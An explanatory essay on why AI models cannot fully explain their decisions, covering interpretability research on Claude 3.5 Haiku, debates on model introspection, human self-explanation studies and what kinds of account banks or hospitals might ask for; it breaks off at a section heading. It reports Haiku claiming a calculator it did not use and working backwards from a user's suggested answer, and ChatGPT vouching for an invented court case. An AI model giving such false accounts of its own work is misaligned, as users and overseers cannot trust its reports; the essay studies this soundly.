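# How people can work with AI systems that cannot fully explain their decisions

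## Why an AI system may be unable to say why it decided

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. People use these models to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, help with decisions, such as what to ask a patient next or whether a loan application looks sound. Developers train a model on a very large body of text, and training adjusts a huge number of numerical settings, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Nobody writes out the rules it uses to reach its answers, so the system is opaque, meaning that its users, and often its builders, cannot trace how it got from an input to a decision.

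When asked for its reasons, a model will nearly always give some, but they may have had nothing to do with its answer. A simple addition problem illustrates this.

### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released by the AI company Anthropic in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, trained a second network to imitate parts of Haiku in a form that is easier to interpret. Its units, called features, often switch on for something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 9" or "Texas". For a given prompt, the researchers could then graph how features influenced one another and the answer. They checked such graphs by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and observing the output.

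The graph for 36 + 59 has two main branches that run in parallel. One estimates the approximate sum. In this branch, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. The other branch computes the final digit. A feature for a number ending in 9 feeds one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds one for a sum ending in 5. Neither branch determines the answer alone, but a sum near 92 that ends in 5 must be 95.

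Right after the model gave the one-word answer 95, the researchers also asked how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9, which is the method schools teach. The researchers computed the graph again for this longer conversation and found the same features behind the 95 as before, with no carrying step among them.

The reply was partly right. The model does add 6 and 9, using something like a memorised table. Carrying the 1 is a valid way to show that 95 is correct, but the model didn't arrive at 95 that way.

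Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two different kinds of learning. The training text contains many passages in which people explain sums, so a model learns to write such explanations by learning to continue that text. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language companion to the research, points out that the model has no such hints when it learns to get a sum right without writing out any steps, and that it develops its own strategies for doing so.

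The researchers estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. But they have causal evidence for the last-digit feature, which also switches on when the model completes the date in a journal citation. For volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped the "6 plus 9" feature for a "9 plus 9" one, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the model uses the feature to compute the last digit.

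Nor is strange arithmetic peculiar to Claude. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* examines three other mid-sized models and finds that they represent numbers as points on a helix. Its proposal is that they add by manipulating these helices, much as one turns the hands of a clock. (That work concerns how models add and leaves aside how they describe it.)

### What happens when someone asks why

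A language model produces an answer by going round a loop:

1. The program cuts the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. These numbers pass through a stack of layers. In each layer one component, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another processes what has arrived at each token.
3. At the last token, the top of the stack yields a score for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness.
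4. The new token joins the text, and the loop starts again.

When a user asks a language model "Why did you say that?", the system adds the question to the end of the text and the model resumes generating, without running a separate routine to inspect the earlier run. The model produces a likely continuation of the conversation, which is usually the kind of reason a person would give, because that is what usually follows such a question in human writing.

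That continuation can draw on the text of the conversation, including any working that the model wrote down and the software kept. It can also draw on some of the earlier computation. The model computes intermediate results in each layer at every token, and attention lets the model use them at later tokens. To save time, the software normally keeps what attention needs in memory, but the same model can recompute it from the same text if the software has discarded it. So while Haiku was writing about carrying the 1, its computation could still draw on at least some of the states behind "near 92" and "ends in 5".

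The explainer *information flow in transformers*, which covers the design that nearly all current language models share, stresses that only some later operations can use a value computed at a given point. A layer can read what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed for them. The last results before a word is produced therefore affect later text only through the word itself, and the final scores of the words that weren't chosen don't carry over.

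Some facts about a decision lie outside the network. For example, the surrounding software sets the temperature, which is the amount of randomness in the choice of words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a test in which a model's reports of its own temperature followed the style of the text it had just written. After a prompt for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. A model also cannot look up which training documents shaped an answer, because it uses its weights to process text and cannot read them as it reads text.

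Even the part of its computation that a model can access is a mass of numbers, with nothing to mark which ones were decisive. To say accurately where 95 came from, the model would need to have learned to translate those numbers into words, and training to predict human text seems to give it little occasion to learn this.

### Sarkar's argument, and the condition in it

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Microsoft researcher Advait Sarkar (2024) argues that a model's explanation of its output is another output, with no more authority than the first. When a user asks for an explanation, the software simply runs the model again. A real explanation of the mechanism would refer to the training data, weights or internal states involved in producing the original output. If the model has no access to that information when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect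 it, "accurately or otherwise". Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are supposed to explain.

Asking for an answer and an explanation together, as in "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer," still does not ground the explanation in the mechanism that produced the answer. Sarkar grants that the request may improve the answer, since the model generates it with the request for an explanation already in its input.

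Asking an AI system to check its own answers can be dangerous in practice. New York lawyers filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT said that it was and that legal databases held it, but this answer came from the same process that had invented the case.

Sarkar is right that an explanation is a further run of the model. But his claim of impossibility is weaker than his title suggests, because it depends on a condition that doesn't fully hold when the model stores intermediate results. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) altered only those stored results for an earlier part of a conversation, without changing the text. Under some prompts, the model's later answers about tampering shifted, which shows that earlier internal states can influence a later self-report.

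Talking to a model cannot settle how much access it has to its own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) observes that the training data include people's reports on their own minds, so a model can produce convincing reports of that sort whether or not they correspond to anything inside it. Testing this access requires experiments that change the model's internal states and observe what it then reports. A review of this work, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. It is sensible to treat a model's stated reasons as unverified until someone has tested them in the setting where people will rely on them.

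### Terms for different kinds of reason

A *causal account* states what actually produced a decision. For example, a causal account of Haiku's answer is that it combined a rough total near 92 with a last digit of 5 to get 95. A *justification* gives reasons that support a decision, whether or not they produced it, as carrying the 1 supports 95. Sarkar is reluctant to use even the word "justification" for what models write, since it suggests that the model reflected. But a model's justification can be good or bad on its merits, just as a proof supports a theorem no matter who wrote it. A justification is also often what people need. As Sarkar himself notes, when a model writes a spreadsheet formula, an explanation of what the formula does is far more useful to the user than an explanation of how the model came up with it.

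An explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that drove the decision, and *plausible* if it sounds right to its reader. Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan and cites the applicant's low income. This explanation is faithful if income did drive the recommendation, but it would sound just as right if the applicant's postcode had driven it instead.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. He argues that training on what people find compelling favours the lovely ones. He tested models' explanations of a technical task, not of themselves. In a domain where the models could observe little of what caused the results, the rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher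 than the rate of correct explanations. Where they could observe a lot, the rate of correct explanations was 30 points higher. The explanations were coherent in both domains, so a reader could not have detected either failure from their coherence.

*Confabulation* is giving a false account of one's own reasons without intending to deceive. Haiku's story about carrying the 1 is an example. The word comes from the study of people, who do it too. The opposite would be *introspection*, which is reporting one's inner processes through access to them rather than inferring them from behaviour or general knowledge. *In-Context Neurofeedback* gives hunger as an everyday example, since you know you're hungry without having to watch yourself walk to the fridge.

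People call two kinds of model output explanations, and each relates differently to the model's answer. A *self-explanation* is the model's statement, before or after its answer, of why it gave that answer. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that rates a film review as positive and lists "fantastic" and "memorable" as its reasons. A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, such as working out that the square root of 64 is 8 before giving 0.8 as the square root of 0.64. These steps become part of the model's input, so they can help cause the answer, which an explanation written afterwards can't do.

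A model's chain of thought may not be faithful to how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Haiku while it wrote such chains. When it found the square root of 0.64, their graph of its internal steps showed it computing the root of 64. For the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator. It had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation, though the researchers add that their method could have missed one. In another version, the user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the model's steps changed to fit it. Estimates of how often this happens in ordinary use vary with the test.

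### Who wants to know

Haiku's stated reasons do sometimes match its internal processing. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one further symptom to enquire about. The model proposed visual disturbances, explaining that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph showed active features for pre-eclampsia, although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely suggestion became loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder. The researchers describe this as a textbook case, and it does not justify trusting the model's medical answers in general.

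If the same exchange took place in a hospital, the user, meaning the person who acts on the answer, would be the doctor. She needs to know whether the question is a good one and whether anything is missing, and she can judge the rationale against her own training. A sound justification is useful to her even if the model reached its suggestion in some other way, but it misleads her if she takes it as evidence that the model weighed the findings as she would have.

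The patient, whom the decision affects, probably never sees the model's text. She may want to know which facts about her counted, whether they were correct, and what she could say or show to change the outcome. A well-written medical rationale doesn't help her contest the decision if it leaves out the deciding fact.

The developer who built the system, or the auditor who must judge whether a hospital should use it at all, needs causal accounts of its suggestions. A plausible rationale is of very little use for this purpose. The auditor has to check over many cases whether the suggestion depends on the blood pressure and the pregnancy or on something that shouldn't matter, such as how a nurse phrased the notes. Unlike the doctor and patient, the auditor may be able to rerun the model on altered cases and, with the developer's help, look inside it.

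Anyone who presents a model's decisions to people has several tasks, which follow a fairly natural order. It helps to know first how well people explain their own judgements, because they tend to hold the model to that standard. The next tasks are to decide what kind of explanation to ask for, test whether the stated reasons drove the answer, and find out what the developer can add from examining the model's internals. The remaining tasks are to question the system in conversation, present its answers so that users accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones, record what it contributed, and give reasons to the person affected.

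## How well people explain their own judgements

To check whether someone's account of a decision is true, a psychologist needs to know from another source what produced the decision. One way is to plant a cause, for instance by changing a single detail for half of the participants, and see whether people mention it. Another is to collect many choices from one person, work out statistically what they depended on, and compare that with what the person says. Studies using the first method have mostly shown people giving false reasons, while people in studies using the second have been much more accurate, though still wrong fairly often.

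### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed the research on whether people can report their own thinking and added some small experiments of their own. In the most famous one, interviewers posing as consumer researchers laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. All four pairs were identical. People favoured the right-hand end of the row, and picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked outright whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried look at the interviewer. (The researchers found this effect by accident. They had been trying to influence people with the smell of the garments, which didn't work.)

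In another experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then answered some apparently unrelated questions. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Memorising the related words doubled the rate of the expected answer from 10% to 20% across eight such pairs. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenter asked about the word pairs directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them, but their answers had little to do with who had really been affected. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many people reported an influence as had probably been influenced.

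People also credit influences that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

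Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by asking themselves what could plausibly have caused it, drawing on what their culture teaches about causes, rather than by looking back at what went on in their heads. The knit of a stocking, for example, seems a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. Haiku's story about carrying the 1 probably had a similar origin.

If people explain their judgements only by judging what is plausible, a stranger who doesn't know their thoughts should explain those judgements just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long application file for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five facts: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the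 reader expected to meet her. Readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence their own judgements.

The researchers measured how closely these answers correlated with the real effects. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no such relation. For intelligence, the correlation was 0.94 for the readers' reports and 0.98 for the outsiders' guesses. Both groups were accurate because it is common knowledge that good grades suggest intelligence. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports correlated −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate.

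Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Even researchers who reject their other conclusions use this test.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues studied people whose explanations could not have drawn on the real cause. To treat these people's severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. After this operation, anything that appears to the left of where a patient is looking reaches only the right half of the brain, and anything that appears to the right reaches only the left half, which controls speech in most people.

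In the best-known trial, from the 1970s, the researchers showed a snow scene to the right half of a patient's brain and a chicken's claw to the left half, then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken. His left hand pointed to a shovel, which goes with snow. When the researchers asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half of his brain had not seen the snow, but it could see the shovel and immediately came up with a reason for it. Gazzaniga called this process "the interpreter".

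Only a handful of patients have taken part in such experiments, all with a long history of epilepsy and major surgery. Their answers show that a person can fluently fill a gap in self-knowledge without noticing it, but not how often people with intact brains do the same. The patients' situation resembles that of a language model that reports its own temperature setting without direct access to it.

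In a 2005 *Science* paper, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported something similar in healthy people. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts how participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Many explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some cited features that only that face had. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

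People explained choices they had not made much as they explained their real ones. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers found no significant difference in how certain, specific or emotional the two sets of reasons were, so a listener could not have used these qualities to pick out the false ones.

It's less clear that the participants were blind to the swap. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked and then explain some of their ratings. The researchers changed three of these ratings by three points on a ten-point scale, and people missed nearly 41% of the changes. But when told that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, they gave the false rating in only 3% of cases. So people seem to remember their first judgement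 fairly well even while defending a different one.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, go further and argue that people often notice the swap and keep quiet. They ran two experiments with 64 people, using a computer instead of a card trick, and gave participants five seconds to look at each photograph before they spoke. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened on the swapped trials whether or not the participant said anything, and after the experiment people pointed to swaps they hadn't mentioned. They may have kept quiet for ordinary reasons, such as suspecting that they had pressed the wrong key or not wanting to accuse the experimenter of cheating.

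Grassi and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. People's pupils can widen without their being aware of anything, and people who have just learned about a trick may overestimate how much of it they noticed. In the first experiment, only 11 participants contributed pupil data on swaps that they never reported. But if the argument is even partly right, some of the famous explanations were not confabulations, because the speakers knew they were defending a choice they had not made. Those speakers would have been more self-aware than they seemed, but less honest. The listener hears a fluent but false reason in either case.

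### Estate agents and the asking price

The experiments with swapped photographs and identical stockings put participants in odd situations where they had no expertise. *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, 1987) tested professionals in their own field. Estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, toured a house that was for sale and received a thick pack of information about it. The packs differed only in the asking price, which ranged from $65,900 to $83,900.

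Agents who saw the lowest asking price valued the house at about $67,800 on average, and those who saw the highest valued it at about $75,200. An $18,000 difference in asking price therefore moved their valuations by about $7,400, or 41% of that difference. For business students with no experience of property, the figure was 48%. The sample of agents was small, but a second experiment with a more expensive house produced the same pattern.

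Being influenced by an asking price isn't foolish in itself, since the seller may know something about the house. What matters here is how the agents accounted for their valuations. Few of them named the asking price among their main considerations, and they were less willing than the students to admit that it had played a part. Agents learn to value a house from its features and from recent sales nearby, and that is how they explained what they had done. Their training seems to have given them a better explanation than the students had, without protecting them much from the influence. (Experts who repeat an AI agent's arguments as their own raise a similar problem.)

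### What the critics of Nisbett and Wilson say

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several limits to their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. A participant who denied the effect of position may have wanted to avoid looking silly. The planted cause may have been only one of several, and people may have been right to name another as more important. The experiments also did not rule out that people are sometimes accurate, for instance when someone has told them beforehand to watch their own thinking.

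The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied a year later. According to their abstract on PhilArchive, they objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used the wrong statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and stated their claim in a form that no evidence could refute. When Smith and Miller reanalysed the study of the crisis-centre applicant, they found clear signs that people did have access to their own thinking.

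The design of that study helps to explain how the same data could support both sides. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so a woman who read about the spilled coffee could not observe how she would have rated the applicant without it. The researchers still counted her as wrong if her answer didn't match the difference between two groups. They also averaged over all the readers before computing the correlations, which can hide people who knew quite well what had influenced them. Finally, with five facts in the file, each correlation rested on only five pairs of numbers, which makes a figure like 0.14 very unstable.

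*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) argues that a fair test has to ask people about whatever actually drove their choice, and that position may not have driven choices in the stockings study. Perhaps people looked at the stockings from left to right and followed a rule such as "if the next pair is as good as the last, go with the next". The right-most pair would then tend to be chosen because of the rule, and people who denied that position had influenced them would be right. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that people carried over a shopper's habit of holding off on choosing the first things they see.

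In a commentary on Newell and Shanks, a philosopher asks why people said they had chosen the best stockings if they were following that rule. The philosopher's answer is that the experiment strongly encourages people to make something up. No pair was better than another, so nobody could report a good reason for their choice, and any reason about quality had to be false. Judging introspection from such a case would be like judging colour vision in a dark room. *Telling Just What We Know (2025)* makes the related complaint that sceptics treat the causes of a decision process as the process itself, and then fault people for failing to observe those causes.

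These objections seriously weaken the claim that people have no access to their reasons, but they do much less to weaken the finding that people can be confident and wrong about a particular influence. The estate agents were assessing a real house and had plenty of good reasons to report, yet they left out something that had changed their figures by thousands of dollars. The critics lacked a test in which people have real reasons and the researcher can find out what they are. According to the commentary, such a test would be very hard to design.

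### A hundred choices between homes

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 American participants in all. In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between two options, each with nine attributes shown in a table. Two of these studies used homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Afterwards, people reported how much each attribute had mattered to them.

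To find out what had really mattered, the researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices. The simplest model assumes that a person gives each attribute a weight, multiplies it by the option's score on that attribute, and adds up the results. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, with scores from 0 to 1. A large home with a poor kitchen might score 0.9 and 0.1, for a total of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.695. A smaller home with a good kitchen might score 0.5 and 0.9, for a total of 0.555, so this person picks the large home. A researcher who sees only the choices can work backwards to look for the weights that best reproduce them. This takes many choices, which is why there were 100.

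Some people take shortcuts instead of adding things up in this way. Some look at only one attribute. Some treat all the attributes they care about as equally important. Others notice which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. The researchers fitted models of these shortcuts too, and found that only 40% of people used the full weighted sum. Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody did, so they probably misjudged how well people understood their own judgements.

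For each participant, the researchers then computed the correlation between the nine fitted weights and the nine reported ones. They also checked whether people could say which shortcuts, if any, they had used. A participant who guessed would have named the right combination about 17% of the time.

| Choices | Average correlation | Average without people who used one attribute | Reported their method correctly |
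|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

The third column matters because people who use only one attribute have an easy task. If someone chose every home by its size, her fitted weights are 1 for size and 0 for the other eight attributes, so she gets a perfect correlation just by naming size. About half of the participants in the home studies chose this way, compared with 15% in the film study. Leaving them out lowers the average correlations only a little, but a measure that pools everybody's weights drops more, from 0.65 to 0.44 in the first study. People could also report more than which attributes they had ignored. When the researchers looked only at each person's three most important attributes, the average correlations were still 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, and 0.42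 for films.

The remaining two studies tested whether outsiders could do as well. Each new participant saw all the choices that one original participant had made and tried to work out that person's weights and method. These observers did worse, even though they, unlike the original participants, earned money for accuracy. Their average correlation was roughly 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the original participants' average. So these self-reports pass the test that Nisbett and Wilson set. Researchers have since used the same method, comparing fitted with reported weights, on language models.

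Morris and colleagues caution that people might infer their weights without any introspection, from things they know about themselves that an observer doesn't, such as that they have always hated small flats. Two checks count against this explanation, though the researchers say they don't settle the matter. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their weights, and observers who resembled the original chooser in traits such as age and background did no better than other observers.

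Experts had not expected people to do so well. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher. Senior academics were the furthest off, with a mean guess of 0.32. The experts were about right in predicting that 36% of people would describe their own method correctly.

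The set-up made it easier in some ways for participants to explain their choices. The table listed every attribute by name, and the instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. They also had nothing to hide, whereas someone choosing between people might not want to know, or to say, that an accent had swayed her. Individual results varied widely around the averages, from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

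### Parents choosing a school

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) used a similar method in *Parental rights or parental wrongs* and reached a gloomier conclusion. In one of their four studies, 202 parents of children of high-school age made 14 choices, each among three imaginary high schools. The schools differed in seven features, including graduation rate, average score on a college entrance test, and how other parents rated them. The parents then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each feature.

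The average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.54. Even a parent with perfect self-knowledge would not have scored 1, because 14 choices give only a rough estimate of anyone's weights. But when the researchers simulated parents who followed their stated weights exactly, the correlation was 0.77, so the real parents still fell well short. In 464 of the 2,828 choices, or about 16%, the stated and fitted weights favoured different schools.

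This 0.54 is not directly comparable with the 0.80 for homes, because the two correlations measure different kinds of self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues computed a correlation for each person across the attributes, which shows whether someone knows, for example, that size mattered more to her than the kitchen. Cash and Oppenheimer computed one for each attribute across the parents, which shows whether those who claim to care most about graduation rates do care more than other parents. A mother could know the order of her own priorities and still do badly on the second measure, since it depends on how she uses the percentage scale compared with everyone else. The simulated parents also all used a weighted sum, while many real parents may have taken shortcuts.

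The 16% means that if someone had chosen schools for the parents by following what they said mattered to them, about five choices in six would have been the same. That may be good enough for a conversation about what a family wants, but it's less reassuring for an official who surveys parents to decide what to improve. A mixed sample of parents and non-parents did about as well, so being a parent made no clear difference. The result also held in a further study that gave people overall school grades from A to F to help them.

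### Why people trust their own reasons

People seldom notice these errors in themselves. The psychologist Emily Pronin uses the term *introspection illusion* for the belief that we can find out why we did something simply by looking inward. People apply this belief unevenly, giving great weight to their own introspection and very little to anyone else's.

In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that students thought they were less prone to a range of common biases than the average American. In one experiment, most students rated themselves above average on various qualities. The researchers then explained that people tend to do this and asked whether the tendency had affected their ratings. Most said their ratings had been accurate or even too modest.

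Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007), in *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior*, studied where such confidence comes from. People searched their own thoughts for a biased motive and, finding none, concluded that they had not been biased, but they judged others by what they had done. The researchers also recorded people thinking aloud about whether they had been biased and played the recordings to others. The speakers convinced themselves that they had not been, but the listeners were not persuaded, even though they had heard much the same thoughts. Participants who first read about how much of the mind works outside awareness did not claim to be less biased than their peers.

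Nisbett and Wilson had already suggested why introspection feels so dependable. People do have private knowledge of things such as their feelings, intentions and focus of attention, and they easily confuse this with knowledge of how their minds reached a result. An acquaintance of theirs said he knew exactly how he had just recalled his mother's maiden name. He had thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but that doesn't explain how he came up with his uncle's surname. People also rarely encounter evidence that corrects such mistakes. A man who blames his insomnia on stress will always find some stress to blame, and if he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can decide that the stress must have worn him out.

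People's sense of their own insight is a poor guide to how much they have. Morris and colleagues gave participants questionnaires about how much they reflect on themselves and how well they understand themselves, and the scores did not predict whose reports were accurate. A test of whether an AI system explains itself worse than a person does should therefore use the measured accuracy of people's reports, not their confidence in them.

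### When a person's reasons are likely to be right

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people can sometimes explain their own judgements correctly. If a stranger walks up to you and hits you, for example, you will know why you dislike him. They thought people report a cause accurately when they noticed it, when it seems a plausible cause of what they did, and when there are few other plausible causes. The home and film choices meet most of these conditions. Every attribute was in plain view and was a sensible reason for choosing, although having nine attributes left some room for confusion.

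The same conditions suggest that people will miss the mechanics of judgement, such as the order in which they saw things or a contrast with what came just before. They will also miss things that didn't happen, as when someone seems cold because he did not smile. They will tend to overlook small causes of large effects, as well as tone of voice and posture, for which they have few words. Delay should make all of this worse, because people forget what was in front of them and fill the gaps with what usually matters. For example, a loan officer can probably say that an applicant's income counted for more than years in the job, but she is much less likely to know that the application looked good because the one she read just before was hopeless.

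Training can make people's explanations of their judgements more accurate, but it can also lead them to leave things out. Nisbett and Wilson noted that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, whose judgements other researchers had analysed, could report with at least some accuracy how much weight they gave to different evidence. They thought this was because professionals learn explicit rules for weighing evidence and can recite them. Such a rule accurately describes a professional's judgement as long as they follow it. The estate agents could also recite a rule, but it didn't include the asking price, so they didn't mention the price in their explanations.

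Nothing that Morris and colleagues measured accounted for most of the difference between people who knew their own reasons and people who didn't. They suspect that paying attention to a choice while making it helps, but they have not tested this. People's accounts are fairly accurate on average, but that is not enough reason to treat any one professional's account as reliable.

### What reasons are for

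People spend a lot of time asking one another for reasons, even though they can be unreliable guides to their own motives. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) and their later book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), argue that the ability to produce reasons evolved for dealing with others, not to help people understand themselves, or even mainly to help them think well alone. In their view, people give reasons to justify what they have done and to persuade, and they examine other people's reasons to decide whom and what to believe.

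This implies that people should be less critical of the reasons they produce than of the ones they receive. Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016) by adapting the choice blindness method. Participants solved some reasoning problems and wrote down an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other people, but one was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. They were also more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong, so they were not just being contrary.

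If Mercier and Sperber are right, discussion should correct much of what individuals get wrong. In a standard logic puzzle, a person sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must decide which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that only 9% of people working alone solved a puzzle of this kind, compared with 75% of small groups that discussed it. Someone usually suggested a wrong answer, someone else objected, and the group tended to accept the better argument.

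The evolutionary part of the theory is hard to test, and the experiments would be just as informative without it. A logic puzzle also has an answer that everyone can recognise once they see it, unlike most decisions about patients or loans. A group whose members already agree may only become more certain. But the theory does explain how people manage even though their accounts of themselves are often wrong. A colleague can challenge a bad justification, whether or not it was the real motive, and a person who has given a reason in public has some incentive to stick to it later.

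Arguing about a reason tests whether it is good, but can't by itself show whether it actually led to the judgement. An estate agent could defend her valuation to other agents by citing the size of the house and the prices of neighbouring houses, and they might find nothing wrong with her argument. To find out whether the asking price had influenced her valuation, someone would have to change the asking price and see whether her valuation changed too.

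## Deciding what kind of account to ask for

When a bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications, an engineer, a loan officer, the applicant and an auditor may each want to know why the system rejected an application. The request "explain the decision" is too vague to help any of them. The bank can ask for an account of what caused the decision, a justification that someone can check independently, a record of the system's past reliability, or a statement of what would have changed the decision.

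### Four accounts and the people they suit

A developer tracing a fault needs a causal account. If the bank's model starts refusing people whose payslips have an unusual layout, the developer has to find out which part of the input causes the refusals, and a well-written paragraph about affordability will only mislead her. But a causal account doesn't settle whether a decision was right, since a system can reach a correct answer by an odd method, as Haiku did when it added 36 and 59. Causal accounts also take a lot of work to produce and are usually incomplete, even when researchers can look inside the model.

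A doctor weighing advice, as in the pre-eclampsia case, is often better off with a justification she can check for herself. But she won't learn from it whether something else prompted the suggestion, or what information the model left out. She also has to be able to check it. If it rests on a drug trial she has no time to look up, it may persuade her without her knowing whether it is sound.

A refused loan applicant may get the most from the answer to a *counterfactual question*, which asks what the decision would have been if part of the input had been different. If she learns that she would have got the loan with a slightly higher income, she has something to work towards or dispute. But she doesn't learn whether the bank's rule is fair, or what counted most. A smaller loan or a longer time in her job might also have changed the decision, and whoever writes the refusal letter chooses which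 change to mention. The answer should come from running the system again on an altered application, because a language model's statement of what it would have decided is an unverified self-explanation.

An auditor needs a record of how often the system has been right, on which kinds of case, and compared with what alternative. This record can't show whether any particular decision was right. A system can also have a good record for a bad reason, so an auditor sometimes needs causal accounts too. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) describes a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images. The word described the equipment, not the patient, so the network's accuracy could drop in a hospital with different machines. A bank's record is also incomplete, because the bank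 never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Do machines face a double standard?

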